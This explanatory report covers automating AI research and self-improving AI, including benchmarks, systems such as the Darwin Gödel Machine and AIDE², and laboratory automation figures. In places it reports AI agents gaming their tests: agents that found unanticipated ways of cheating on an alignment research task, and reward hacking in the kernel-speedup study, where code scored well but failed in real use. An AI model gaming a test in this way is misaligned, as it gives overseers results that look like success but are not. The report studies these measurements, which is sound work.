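# Automating AI research: the case for self-improving AI and its promise for disease, climate and other hard problems

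## What it means to automate AI research, and the argument for doing it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), includes science (finding methods that make a model more capable) and engineering (writing and running the software that puts those methods to use). Automation ranges from a chatbot finding a mistake in a researcher's code to the still hypothetical case of an AI system designing and training its own successor with no human help.

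The leading AI companies already give a growing share of this work to their own models, and some researchers want them to go much further. These researchers argue that AI that improves itself could solve problems that people cannot solve soon, or at all, on their own, such as cancer and climate change. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about what is happening now. Some observers think the companies have entered the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. Others think AI tools are a mundane aid, like the modern programming languages that replaced machine code or the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

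### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The frontier models behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing and code. After each batch of predictions, a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge but leaves it a poor assistant.

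Post-training turns the model into a usable product. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task whose result a computer can check, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, and training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. According to Barber and Denain, the practice environments that supply these tasks have become central to how the laboratories train their models. They cite a press report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year.

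Companies run many smaller experiments to produce every finished model, and nobody outside the company hears about most of them. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides this work into six phases. (O\*NET is a US database of occupations and the tasks they involve.) The examples in the table follow an imaginary team whose model makes mistakes when it adds up household budgets.

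| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | The team picks the budget errors over a complaint about slow replies |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | A researcher proposes new practice problems, and a test on two small models, one trained with them and one without |
| Build | Code and datasets | An engineer writes a program that generates the problems and checks the answers |
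| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, service to users | Someone watches the training overnight and restarts it when a chip fails |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, outside work | The team checks whether the model got better at sums or had merely met similar questions in training |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | A memo recommends the new problems for the next large model |

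Epoch AI splits these phases into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement). The ratings in between separate the different things people can mean when they say AI "does" a task. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

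The researchers considered sorting tasks by stage of training instead, but decided against it, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear in every stage. They acknowledge that their list is limited because it describes how people do AI research, and future systems might make progress in completely different ways. The list also concentrates on the research itself. A laboratory must also raise money, hire staff and find buildings, and faster research does not automatically speed these up.

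OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six phases to classify what the company's researchers ask AI to do. It adds that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any one can hold up the rest. In the imaginary project, a good idea for practice problems won't help if the program that marks the answers has a bug.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and agents

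Compute is the processing power that developers use to train models, run them for users and do experiments. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Because all three uses draw on the same kinds of chips, a laboratory without enough chips has to leave some ideas untested, whether people or machines thought of them. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as other obstacles are removed.

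Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability from the same compute. If a new training method reaches a given level of performance with half the processing, a developer can have the same model for half the cost or spend the savings on a better one. Famous advances of this kind include the Transformer, the network design that current frontier models use, and the mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of the network for each piece of text. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, argues that ideas this big come years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Automated AI research bears most directly on algorithmic progress, because a better method is software that a laboratory can adopt without waiting for a chip factory or a power station.

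The systems that do the automated work are mostly agents. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* defines these as systems that use a language model for reasoning and add features such as working memory or tool use. While a plain chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent trying to fix a program can open the files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, for minutes or for days. The ordinary code around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and memory, and sometimes a procedure for trying many solutions and keeping the best.

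### Amdahl's law

How much faster does a project go when AI speeds up one part of it? Less than one might expect, for a reason that the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. Amdahl was writing about machines that split a calculation among several processors, where the steps that nobody can split put a limit on the gain. In its usual form the law reads:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that is sped up, s is that part's speed-up factor, and S is the speed-up factor of the whole.

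Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for writing code and four for choosing the experiment, reviewing the code and interpreting the results. If an agent writes the code ten times faster, the six weeks shrink to 0.6 and the other four stay the same. The project then takes 4.6 weeks, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take four weeks, so a coding agent could make it at most 2.5 times faster.

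If AI also speeds up three of the remaining four weeks of work tenfold, the total drops to 1.9 weeks and the overall speed-up rises to about 5.3. This second step automates half as much work as the first, yet it more than doubles the pace again. Sceptics and optimists can therefore both appeal to the same formula. Sceptics argue that the remaining human work limits the speed-up, and optimists reply that this limit rises steeply as that work disappears.

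Anthropic reports that it has already hit the ceiling, because human review became a new bottleneck as its models produced more code. Its staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. The formula is a simplification because it assumes that the project itself stays the same. A team that can produce code with almost no effort may try ten rough experiments where it once ran a single careful one, and may learn more that way if it has the compute.

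### From Good's machine to the laboratories' plans

The idea predates all the technology above. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave it its classic form in his 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which human intelligence would be "left far behind", in the words that Toner and colleagues quote. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

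Even if a machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be or how long designing it would take. If each improvement is smaller or harder to find than the last, the improvements may peter out. Current definitions emphasize pace. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a dramatic acceleration in which AI makes years of advances in AI within months or less. Observers could in principle check whether that has happened.

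Computer scientists later proposed ways such a machine might work. Der Spiegel (2026) recounts that more than twenty years ago Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an early version, the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) wrote that most of the field was following a "manual AI approach", in which researchers look for the components of intelligence one at a time and trust that somebody will eventually combine them into an extremely complex machine. Clune proposed instead to build an AI-generating algorithm, one that learns how to produce general AI. It would search for better network designs and learning procedures, and invent its own training challenges, moving on to harder ones as it solved them.

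Clune's proposal relied on a pattern in the history of machine learning, in which solutions that computers learn from data have tended to replace those that people design by hand. Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine already cleverer than its makers, whereas Clune's algorithm could begin as something quite simple, much as natural selection, which has no mind, produced human minds. Clune compares such open-ended algorithms to scientists, who check data against a hypothesis and then choose the next experiment.

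In August 2025 Clune, by then at the University of British Columbia, suggested to *MIT Technology Review* that people working alone might not find the innovations AI would need to tackle problems such as cancer and climate change. Clune raised this as a possibility and did not claim to have shown where the limits of human researchers are. Clune has a stake in the question as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says that superintelligent AI could make it possible to cure all diseases.

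The large laboratories were moving in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the use of AI tools in research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. In recursive self-improvement, each improved system is better at making the next improvement. By January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) described it as an industry-wide theme, though Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned there that the real world is far messier than the board games in which earlier self-taught systems had excelled. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic writes that current trends point towards AI that can develop its own successor, but that this outcome is not inevitable.

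These companies are less enthusiastic in public than their goals suggest. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper and to help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. But it also writes that these benefits do not make rapid recursive self-improvement an outcome to pursue. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

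### The argument in six premises

Advocates usually make the case for self-improving AI in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. AI can do a growing share of AI research.
2. This makes AI improve faster.
3. The gain can feed itself, because better AI is also better at AI research.
4. Much more capable AI would solve problems such as disease and climate change far sooner.
5. These gains need self-improving AI, or would come much later without it.
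6. The gains outweigh the risks.

If all six hold, people have good reason to build self-improving AI. The first five are factual claims, though the later ones are largely forecasts. The sixth is a value judgment that also depends on factual estimates of the gains and risks.

The second premise does not follow from the first. AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code without changing the pace of progress much, if coding was not the bottleneck. Experts at Toner and colleagues' 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off as automation spread. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

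The second premise requires only that AI make research faster, while the third requires that research keep accelerating. If AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then stays at that level, ten years of progress take five. For research to keep accelerating, each better generation of AI has to raise the pace again, by enough to offset the loss of the easy improvements, which have already been made. Even if the third premise is false, there is still a weaker case in which AI improves faster than it otherwise would, but without continuing to accelerate.

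The fourth premise is that the skills of an automated AI researcher will carry over to the rest of science. Anthropic expects this, but it applies Amdahl's law here too, because even with more intelligence, no one can learn what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. How much sooner a cure arrives depends on how much of the wait is for ideas rather than for trials, factories and permits.

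Without the fifth premise, the first four amount to a much less controversial case for using AI in medicine and climate research. Some AI researchers dispute the fifth premise. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) argues that improving human research along with the AI, and keeping people in the loop, will reach the goal faster and more safely. The premise's stronger claim, that a cure for Alzheimer's disease is impossible without self-improving AI, would be very hard to show. Its weaker claim, that the cure would come later without it, is easier to believe, but then the length of the delay matters a great deal, since a delay of two years would justify much less risk than a delay of fifty.

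A person can accept the argument up to this point and still reject the sixth premise. Someone with an incurable illness may weigh delay differently from someone in good health, without either being wrong about the facts. Many of the people who would bear the risk have also had no say in the decision. OpenAI's position is that whether and how to proceed must depend on the ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices.

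## What counts as AI improving itself

The argument for self-improving AI depends on AI getting better at AI research as it improves. People also use "self-improving" for several things that fall short of this, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase is, and links the term's current popularity to AI systems' growing ability to write code without supervision. But a system that writes code may not be improving any AI, or may be improving an AI other than itself.

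Researchers who build self-improving AI define the term differently. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, use it for a loop that rewrites an agent's code, with each round editing the last accepted version. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, uses a stricter definition, in which each upgraded system must further improve the process that produces its successors. The argument for self-improving AI depends on the stricter definition, because a loop can produce better agents for a while even if none of them is better at running the loop.

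### Four kinds of AI involvement, with a test for each

| Kind | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a research tool | A person uses AI for some of the work and decides what goes into the new system | Would the work stop if the person stopped making decisions? |
| AI that makes parts of AI systems | Something AI produced, such as training data, feedback, code or a training method, goes into an AI system | Does the system do better with that part than without it, on questions that played no role in making the part? |
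| AI that rewrites itself | An AI system changes its own code or weights | Does the changed version carry out the next round of changes? |
| Recursive self-improvement | Each improved system is better at making the next improvement | With the same starting point and budget, does the improved system make better improvements than its predecessor? |

The imaginary team whose model makes mistakes with household budgets could do all four. A researcher who asks a chatbot why a program crashed is using AI as a tool. If a model writes the practice problems for the next training run, AI has made part of that run. If the team then hands the whole job to an agent, and the agent rewrites the code that controls how it searches for good problems and then runs on the new code, the agent has rewritten itself. The improvement is recursive only if the rewritten agent also finds better rewrites than the old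 one would have.

The test for recursion needs a common starting point because improvements usually get harder to find. If an old agent raises a program's score from 50 to 55, and its successor then raises it from 55 to 58, the smaller gain does not mean the successor is worse at improving programs, since it had the harder job. A fair comparison gives both agents the program that scores 50 and the same amount of money. If the old agent reaches 55 and the successor reaches 58, the successor passes.

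Others draw the boundaries differently. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a five-level scheme by 35 researchers. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, a founder of Recursive (the company Jeff Clune co-founded) distinguishes self-improvement from asking AI to make some other thing better, which the founder calls "just improvement" even when the other thing is a machine-learning system. Even a high share of AI-written code at a laboratory does not establish which of the four is happening.

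### Data, feedback and code made by AI

AI has been making parts of AI systems for years. A language model can write practice problems with worked answers, a program can discard the ones with wrong answers, and developers can train the next model on the rest. Models can also supply feedback. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, published in 2022, uses a model to make many of these comparisons instead, guided by a written list of principles.

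Models also check the quality of practice tasks. The Frontis team built 5,758 tasks in machine-learning engineering, many of them from data and contests on the website Kaggle. A language model checked each task for faults such as leaked answers, too little data or a target that a trivial rule could hit, and the team kept only the tasks the model recommended. Because a model may overlook a fault that another model would later exploit, the team also required every task to run and return a valid score, which a computer can check without judging quality.

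Agents can now make some of the decisions about training as well as produce the training material. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) let agents decide which examples a small model should learn from, in what order, or how to reward its answers. The model, training budget and scoring stayed the same, so only the agents' strategy could make the difference. The agents saw scores on one set of questions, and the researchers kept other sets hidden. In the best case, a model trained on mathematics examples selected by the agents solved 14 of the 30 problems from a 2025 competition (47%) at least once in 32 tries, compared with ten (33%) after training on a random selection.

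The held-out questions also exposed a failure. One strategy for rewarding answers scored 52.4% on the questions the agents could see, compared with 49.0% for the plain reward, but on a separate set of 500 mathematics problems it scored 42.0%, compared with 46.8%. An agent that tries many strategies and keeps the highest scorer will sometimes keep one that merely suits the questions it can see, so the test for a part requires fresh questions.

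Agents have also devised training methods. Anthropic gave nine of them the alignment research problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, as people might be to a future AI. It measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000. They also found ways of cheating that Anthropic had not anticipated. The company limits its conclusion to problems whose outcomes can be graded.

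The best-known maker of parts is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It starts with a working program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes changes to the code. The system runs each new version, stores the promising ones in a database, and includes some of them in the prompt for Gemini's next changes. Google DeepMind reported that a rule found this way for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel, a small program that carries out one basic operation on an AI chip, 23% faster. Because Gemini's training uses that kernel constantly, the change cut training time by 1%.

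Gemini helped make the training of Gemini cheaper, which comes close to a closed loop, though a weak one. A laboratory that saves 1% of its training time can train about 1% longer for the same money, and nothing suggests that a model trained 1% longer would be noticeably better at finding the next saving. The 23% kernel speedup reduced training time by only 1% because the kernel takes up a small part of the training, an example of Amdahl's law.

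Other groups have since built similar systems. Later in 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system designed to need far fewer attempts. Sakana reports that ShinkaEvolve solved hard optimization problems with only 150 samples. The system also found a new way to spread work among the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model. An earlier Sakana project with Oxford and Cambridge used a language model to invent a method for training language models on people's preferences.

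AI research does not become self-improvement merely because people are no longer involved. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues) describes an Amazon system that post-trained a model with 30 billion weights over four rounds and several weeks, with no human in the loop. The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public contest, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth of roughly 4,000. The system was highly autonomous in a job that occupies whole teams. To count as improving itself, however, a system like this would have to put the model it has trained in charge of the next round.

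### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine depended on proofs that are rarely practical, so its successors try a change and measure its effect. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, by Clune's group at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI.

Sakana's system begins with a single coding agent, a language model with a simple harness. The agent takes a benchmark of programming tasks, and then, according to Fortune, the researchers prompt it to examine the logs of its own performance. It proposes a change to its own code, and the changed agent takes the benchmark. The system keeps an archive of variants instead of only the current best, so a later change can build on an agent that looked mediocre at the time. Sakana reports that this process raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, by 30 percentage points,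 more than doubling it.

This system passes the test for self-rewriting because the changed agents go on to make further changes. Whether it passes the test for recursion depends on how well skill at software engineering tracks the ability to improve its own design, since the system uses the first as a proxy for the second, as Srikanth and colleagues point out. The proxy is reasonable because an agent's harness is software, but an agent could get much better at fixing known faults in someone else's program without getting better at working out what would improve an agent.

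Later systems were designed to target the ability to self-improve more directly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from Schmidhuber's group, selects which agents to build on based on how well their descendants perform. HyperAgents can also rewrite the routine that proposes the rewrites. Sakana says it has seen self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in use.

Unlike all these systems, which change only the harness, *Frontis-MA1* changes the language model's weights. Its developers trained a model with 35 billion weights to draft, improve, debug and combine machine-learning programs, and rewarded it according to how well the programs ran. On 22 Kaggle contests, with the same harness before and after training, the share of attempts good enough for a medal rose from 39% to 61%. Training therefore made the model better at improving other programs. But the developers designed and ran that training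 themselves. They describe the model as generation 1, and a test for recursion would need a second generation trained by the first.

### How AIDE² works

AIDE², which the company Weco AI described in September 2026, comes closer than most systems to testing for recursion directly. In its inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In its outer loop, another agent tries to improve the research agent.

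The inner loop starts with existing code for a task. The research agent writes a new version, runs it, sees a public score, and uses that score to decide what to try next. It goes on until it has spent a fixed sum of money, which covers both the language model's work and the cost of running the programs. Then it hands in one solution of its choice. Weco scores that solution on data the research agent has never seen, and averages these hidden scores over all the tasks:

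g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here a is the research agent, T is the number of tasks, and each r is the hidden score for one task. An agent with hidden scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks would get a grade of 0.7. In practice, Weco ran each task several times and averaged the results. The tasks came from three areas: training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses.

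The outer loop tries to improve the research agent's own code. The outer agent reads the earlier versions and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best one so far. The rewritten agent then works through all the tasks on the same budget as its predecessors. If its grade beats the best so far, the next step edits this version; otherwise, the system discards it.

Without the fixed budget, a rewrite could raise its grade just by using a larger budget. The hidden scores guard against versions that do well only on the public score. This was a real danger, since about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

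In eight days the loop produced 100 agents, including the original. It accepted seven rewrites, the last at step 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the first run may have been better than usual.

The accepted changes are ones a good engineer might have made. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, and could spend its whole budget refining one mediocre idea. The final agent maintains five styles of solution, including a cautious one and one that rewrites aggressively, and every fifth step it tries its best solution in a different style. The original also put its entire history into each request to the language model, while the final agent sends a short summary. By the end of a run, this made the requests about 50 times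 shorter on two of the benchmarks. Other additions seem to do nothing. For example, a rule to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck didn't change the agent's choice in any of the runs Weco replayed.

### Results outside the loop

The loop chose its agents by their grades, so those grades cannot show that the final agent is better in general. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Higher scores are better on all four, but the scales differ.

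| Benchmark | Task | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Optimization puzzles from programming contests | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench | Kaggle contests in machine learning | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | Improving real research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 | Improving the core of a weather-forecasting model | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

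The final agent clearly improves on the original, but its advantage over human engineering is less clear. Its lead on FML-Bench is well within the margin of error. On ALE-Bench, the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down original, so beating it is less of an achievement than two years of work suggests. The weather result is the most surprising, because nothing in the loop resembled weather forecasting, but it comes from one task with three attempts per agent.

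The researchers also measured reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the intended task. They asked the agents to speed up kernels, then put the kernels into real training programs. A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel crashed or lost more than half of its measured speed-up in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the original agent (about 21 of 38 cases) to 32% for the final one (about 12). The human-built agent's rate was 39%. Nobody had set the loop to reduce reward hacking, but choosing agents by hidden scores may have favoured genuine solutions. The final agent's instructions also remind the model that it will face a hidden test. The study does not establish which change caused the fall.

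### Why AIDE² does not settle the question of recursion

Weco's human-built agent did the rewriting throughout the eight-day run and did not change. It improved another agent of the same basic design. Strictly, this is a case of AI making parts, although the researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement.

They know that more is needed, so they ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and made it the outer agent, which rewrote its own code. For comparison, they gave Weco's human-built agent the same code to rewrite. Each had three runs of 50 steps. This is very nearly the ideal test for recursion, because the starting point and the number of steps were the same and only the improver differed.

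The evolved agent finished with an average grade of 0.780 and the human-built agent with 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, while the other took about 40, so it may have been quicker. But three runs each are too few to tell, because luck affects both the solutions a research agent finds and the rewrites the outer agent proposes. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that enough runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive. They can say only that the evolved agent was not obviously worse.

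Another limit is that the language models stayed the same throughout, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. A better harness can improve a model's results, sometimes greatly. On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the original harness, though some of the original harness's runs had ended early because its requests grew too long. On MLE-Bench, however, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the new harness. This hints that stronger models need less help from their harness. If so, improving the harness alone may eventually stop producing gains, and the loop would have to improve the models too.

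*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. It finds no proof yet of self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### Recursive's first results

Recursive aims to automate all of AI research and to have AI work on itself. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reports results on three benchmarks. The company's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks whether the result came from cheating or luck, and uses what it learned to pick the next experiment. It runs many of these threads at once.

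One benchmark tests how well a small language model can predict text after training for five minutes on a single chip. The previous best result came from an online collaboration of several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive's system cut the prediction error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. The second benchmark measures how quickly a small model can be trained to a set standard, and the system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. On the third, it raised the average score for 235 kernels from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware.

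Recursive also restarted the first task from an unoptimized program. The system still reached 0.9344, slightly better than the collaboration's best. The company acknowledges that the system may not have discovered its improvements independently, since its language models may already have learned many of the published tricks.

Amazon, which signed a $410 million cloud-computing agreement with Recursive in July, says in its press release that the system beat a two-year human leaderboard record. The system did beat the record, by less than 3%. Ordinary commercial agents have also beaten records of this kind. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents from OpenAI and Anthropic spent two weeks and about 10,000 runs on a related race, and cut training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the same company says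 it has no strong conviction that methods from such races would carry over to training real models.

By the tests above, Recursive's system makes parts, because its three results improved training programs and kernels but not the system itself. Richard Socher, the company's chief spokesman on the subject, draws a similar line in his conference talk *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which separates truly self-improving research systems from short optimization runs on small models. In Amazon's release, he describes what will follow "if we can close that loop properly".

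### The laboratory as the thing that improves

All the tests so far look for a single system that improves itself. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a newsletter essay, argues that AI progress comes instead from people combining thousands of specialized tools, many of them AI systems. In its view, each tool makes research a little easier, and some of that research produces better tools. An early example is the software that works out how to adjust a network's weights during training. Researchers once had to derive the formulas for this by hand for each new kind of network, and automating the job helped make the deep-learning boom possible.

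On this view the "self" is the whole laboratory, including its people, models and chips. An obvious objection is that this makes recursion too easy to find, since factories have long used machine tools to make better machine tools without runaway improvement. But a laboratory can be tested for recursion just as an agent can. It passes if the same staff, using the same chips, build a better successor with this year's model than with last year's, even if no model has ever changed its own code.

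No laboratory has run that experiment, and it would be hard to run because staff, chips and models all change together from year to year. Anyone who wants to know how much the models contribute has to estimate it from records of the work they do and from how fast new models improve.

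## How much of the laboratories' work AI now does

Most of the public evidence comes from figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own staff in 2026. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents run for more hours than its researchers work. People at both companies still choose the goals and decide which results to pursue.

The companies also chose what to measure and what to release. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues wrote that the evidence on automated AI research depended on "patchy, voluntary releases". More evidence has come out since, but most of it measures activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time, because activity is easier to count than progress.

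### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Both figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Anthropic's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never enter the codebase. Even for merged code, where the figure is 80%, people may type less than the other 20%, because the company's method for attributing lines to Claude misses some of them and other software generated some of the rest.

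The share of lines that AI writes doesn't measure the thinking that comes before the code. In the imaginary household-budget project, Claude might write all thousand lines of the program that generates practice problems, while a researcher contributes one sentence saying that the problems should include refunds, because the model gets those wrong. A line count would credit Claude with the whole job, even though the program might have been useless without the researcher's sentence.

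Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It started to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The timing strongly suggests that Claude caused most of the increase.

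But the company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An agent that writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100 triples the line count without making the program do anything more. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which independently evaluates AI models, has tried to estimate from the eightfold figure how much faster research now goes, though others at METR disagree with the result.

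Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work. The company gained a more reliable service, which is worth something, but probably less than four years of an engineer's time.

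Quality is harder to measure than quantity. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about it, but many believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026. The complaint was mostly that other engineers found the code hard to understand and build on. Such code can work at first but take up a week of a colleague's time months later, and a count of lines includes both the bad code and its repair as output.

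Claude now also reviews proposed code changes before Anthropic merges them. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused failures of the claude.ai website.

### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra jobs like the 800 fixes.

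This factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time is called researcher uplift. It is more relevant to the argument for self-improving AI than a count of lines of code. But nobody in the poll had done the same work both with and without AI, so they were comparing their real output with what they imagined they would have done in the same month without it. Many had not worked without AI for a long time. One Anthropic employee had written no code by hand for about five months.

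Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than its March poll indicated, citing METR's research showing that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report. It judged that the survey's results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers also applies to the March poll.

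*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI radically sooner. It also argues that better measurements of how much AI raises productivity are hard to get but feasible. The obvious method is to assign tasks at random to researchers with and without AI, but this would slow work at a company where a delay of weeks matters.

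### Success on open-ended tasks

Anthropic also checks whether Claude finishes the work its staff give it. A separate copy of Claude reads the record of each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The company sorts tasks into four levels, from trivial to open-ended. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

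In one task at this level, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and a person would normally have needed two or three days.

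That is impressive, but the task also has a clear outcome, since the jobs either crash or they don't. When an engineer asks why a model scored badly on a test, Claude can give a plausible wrong answer that the engineer accepts. The judge may well count that session as a success because it contains no correction. Using Claude to judge Claude adds to this risk, because both may find the same wrong answers convincing.

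The tasks also change from month to month, and Anthropic warns that such changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. It avoids this problem in another test by repeating it in the same form for every new model.

### The training-code test

In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

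If the original program took 52 minutes, Opus 4 would have cut it to about 17 minutes, the person to 13, and Mythos Preview to one. Anthropic warns against treating this 52-fold speed-up as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains a frontier model.

The comparison between models is more informative, because each had the same program and the same checks. It shows a very large improvement within a year at this kind of work. The comparison with people is less exact, since a person with several weeks might get far beyond 4. The test covers only work where somebody has already chosen the goal and a computer can measure the result, which is why Anthropic has separate tests of research judgment.

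### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader figure, reporting that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of AI R&D their AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how they divide their compute.

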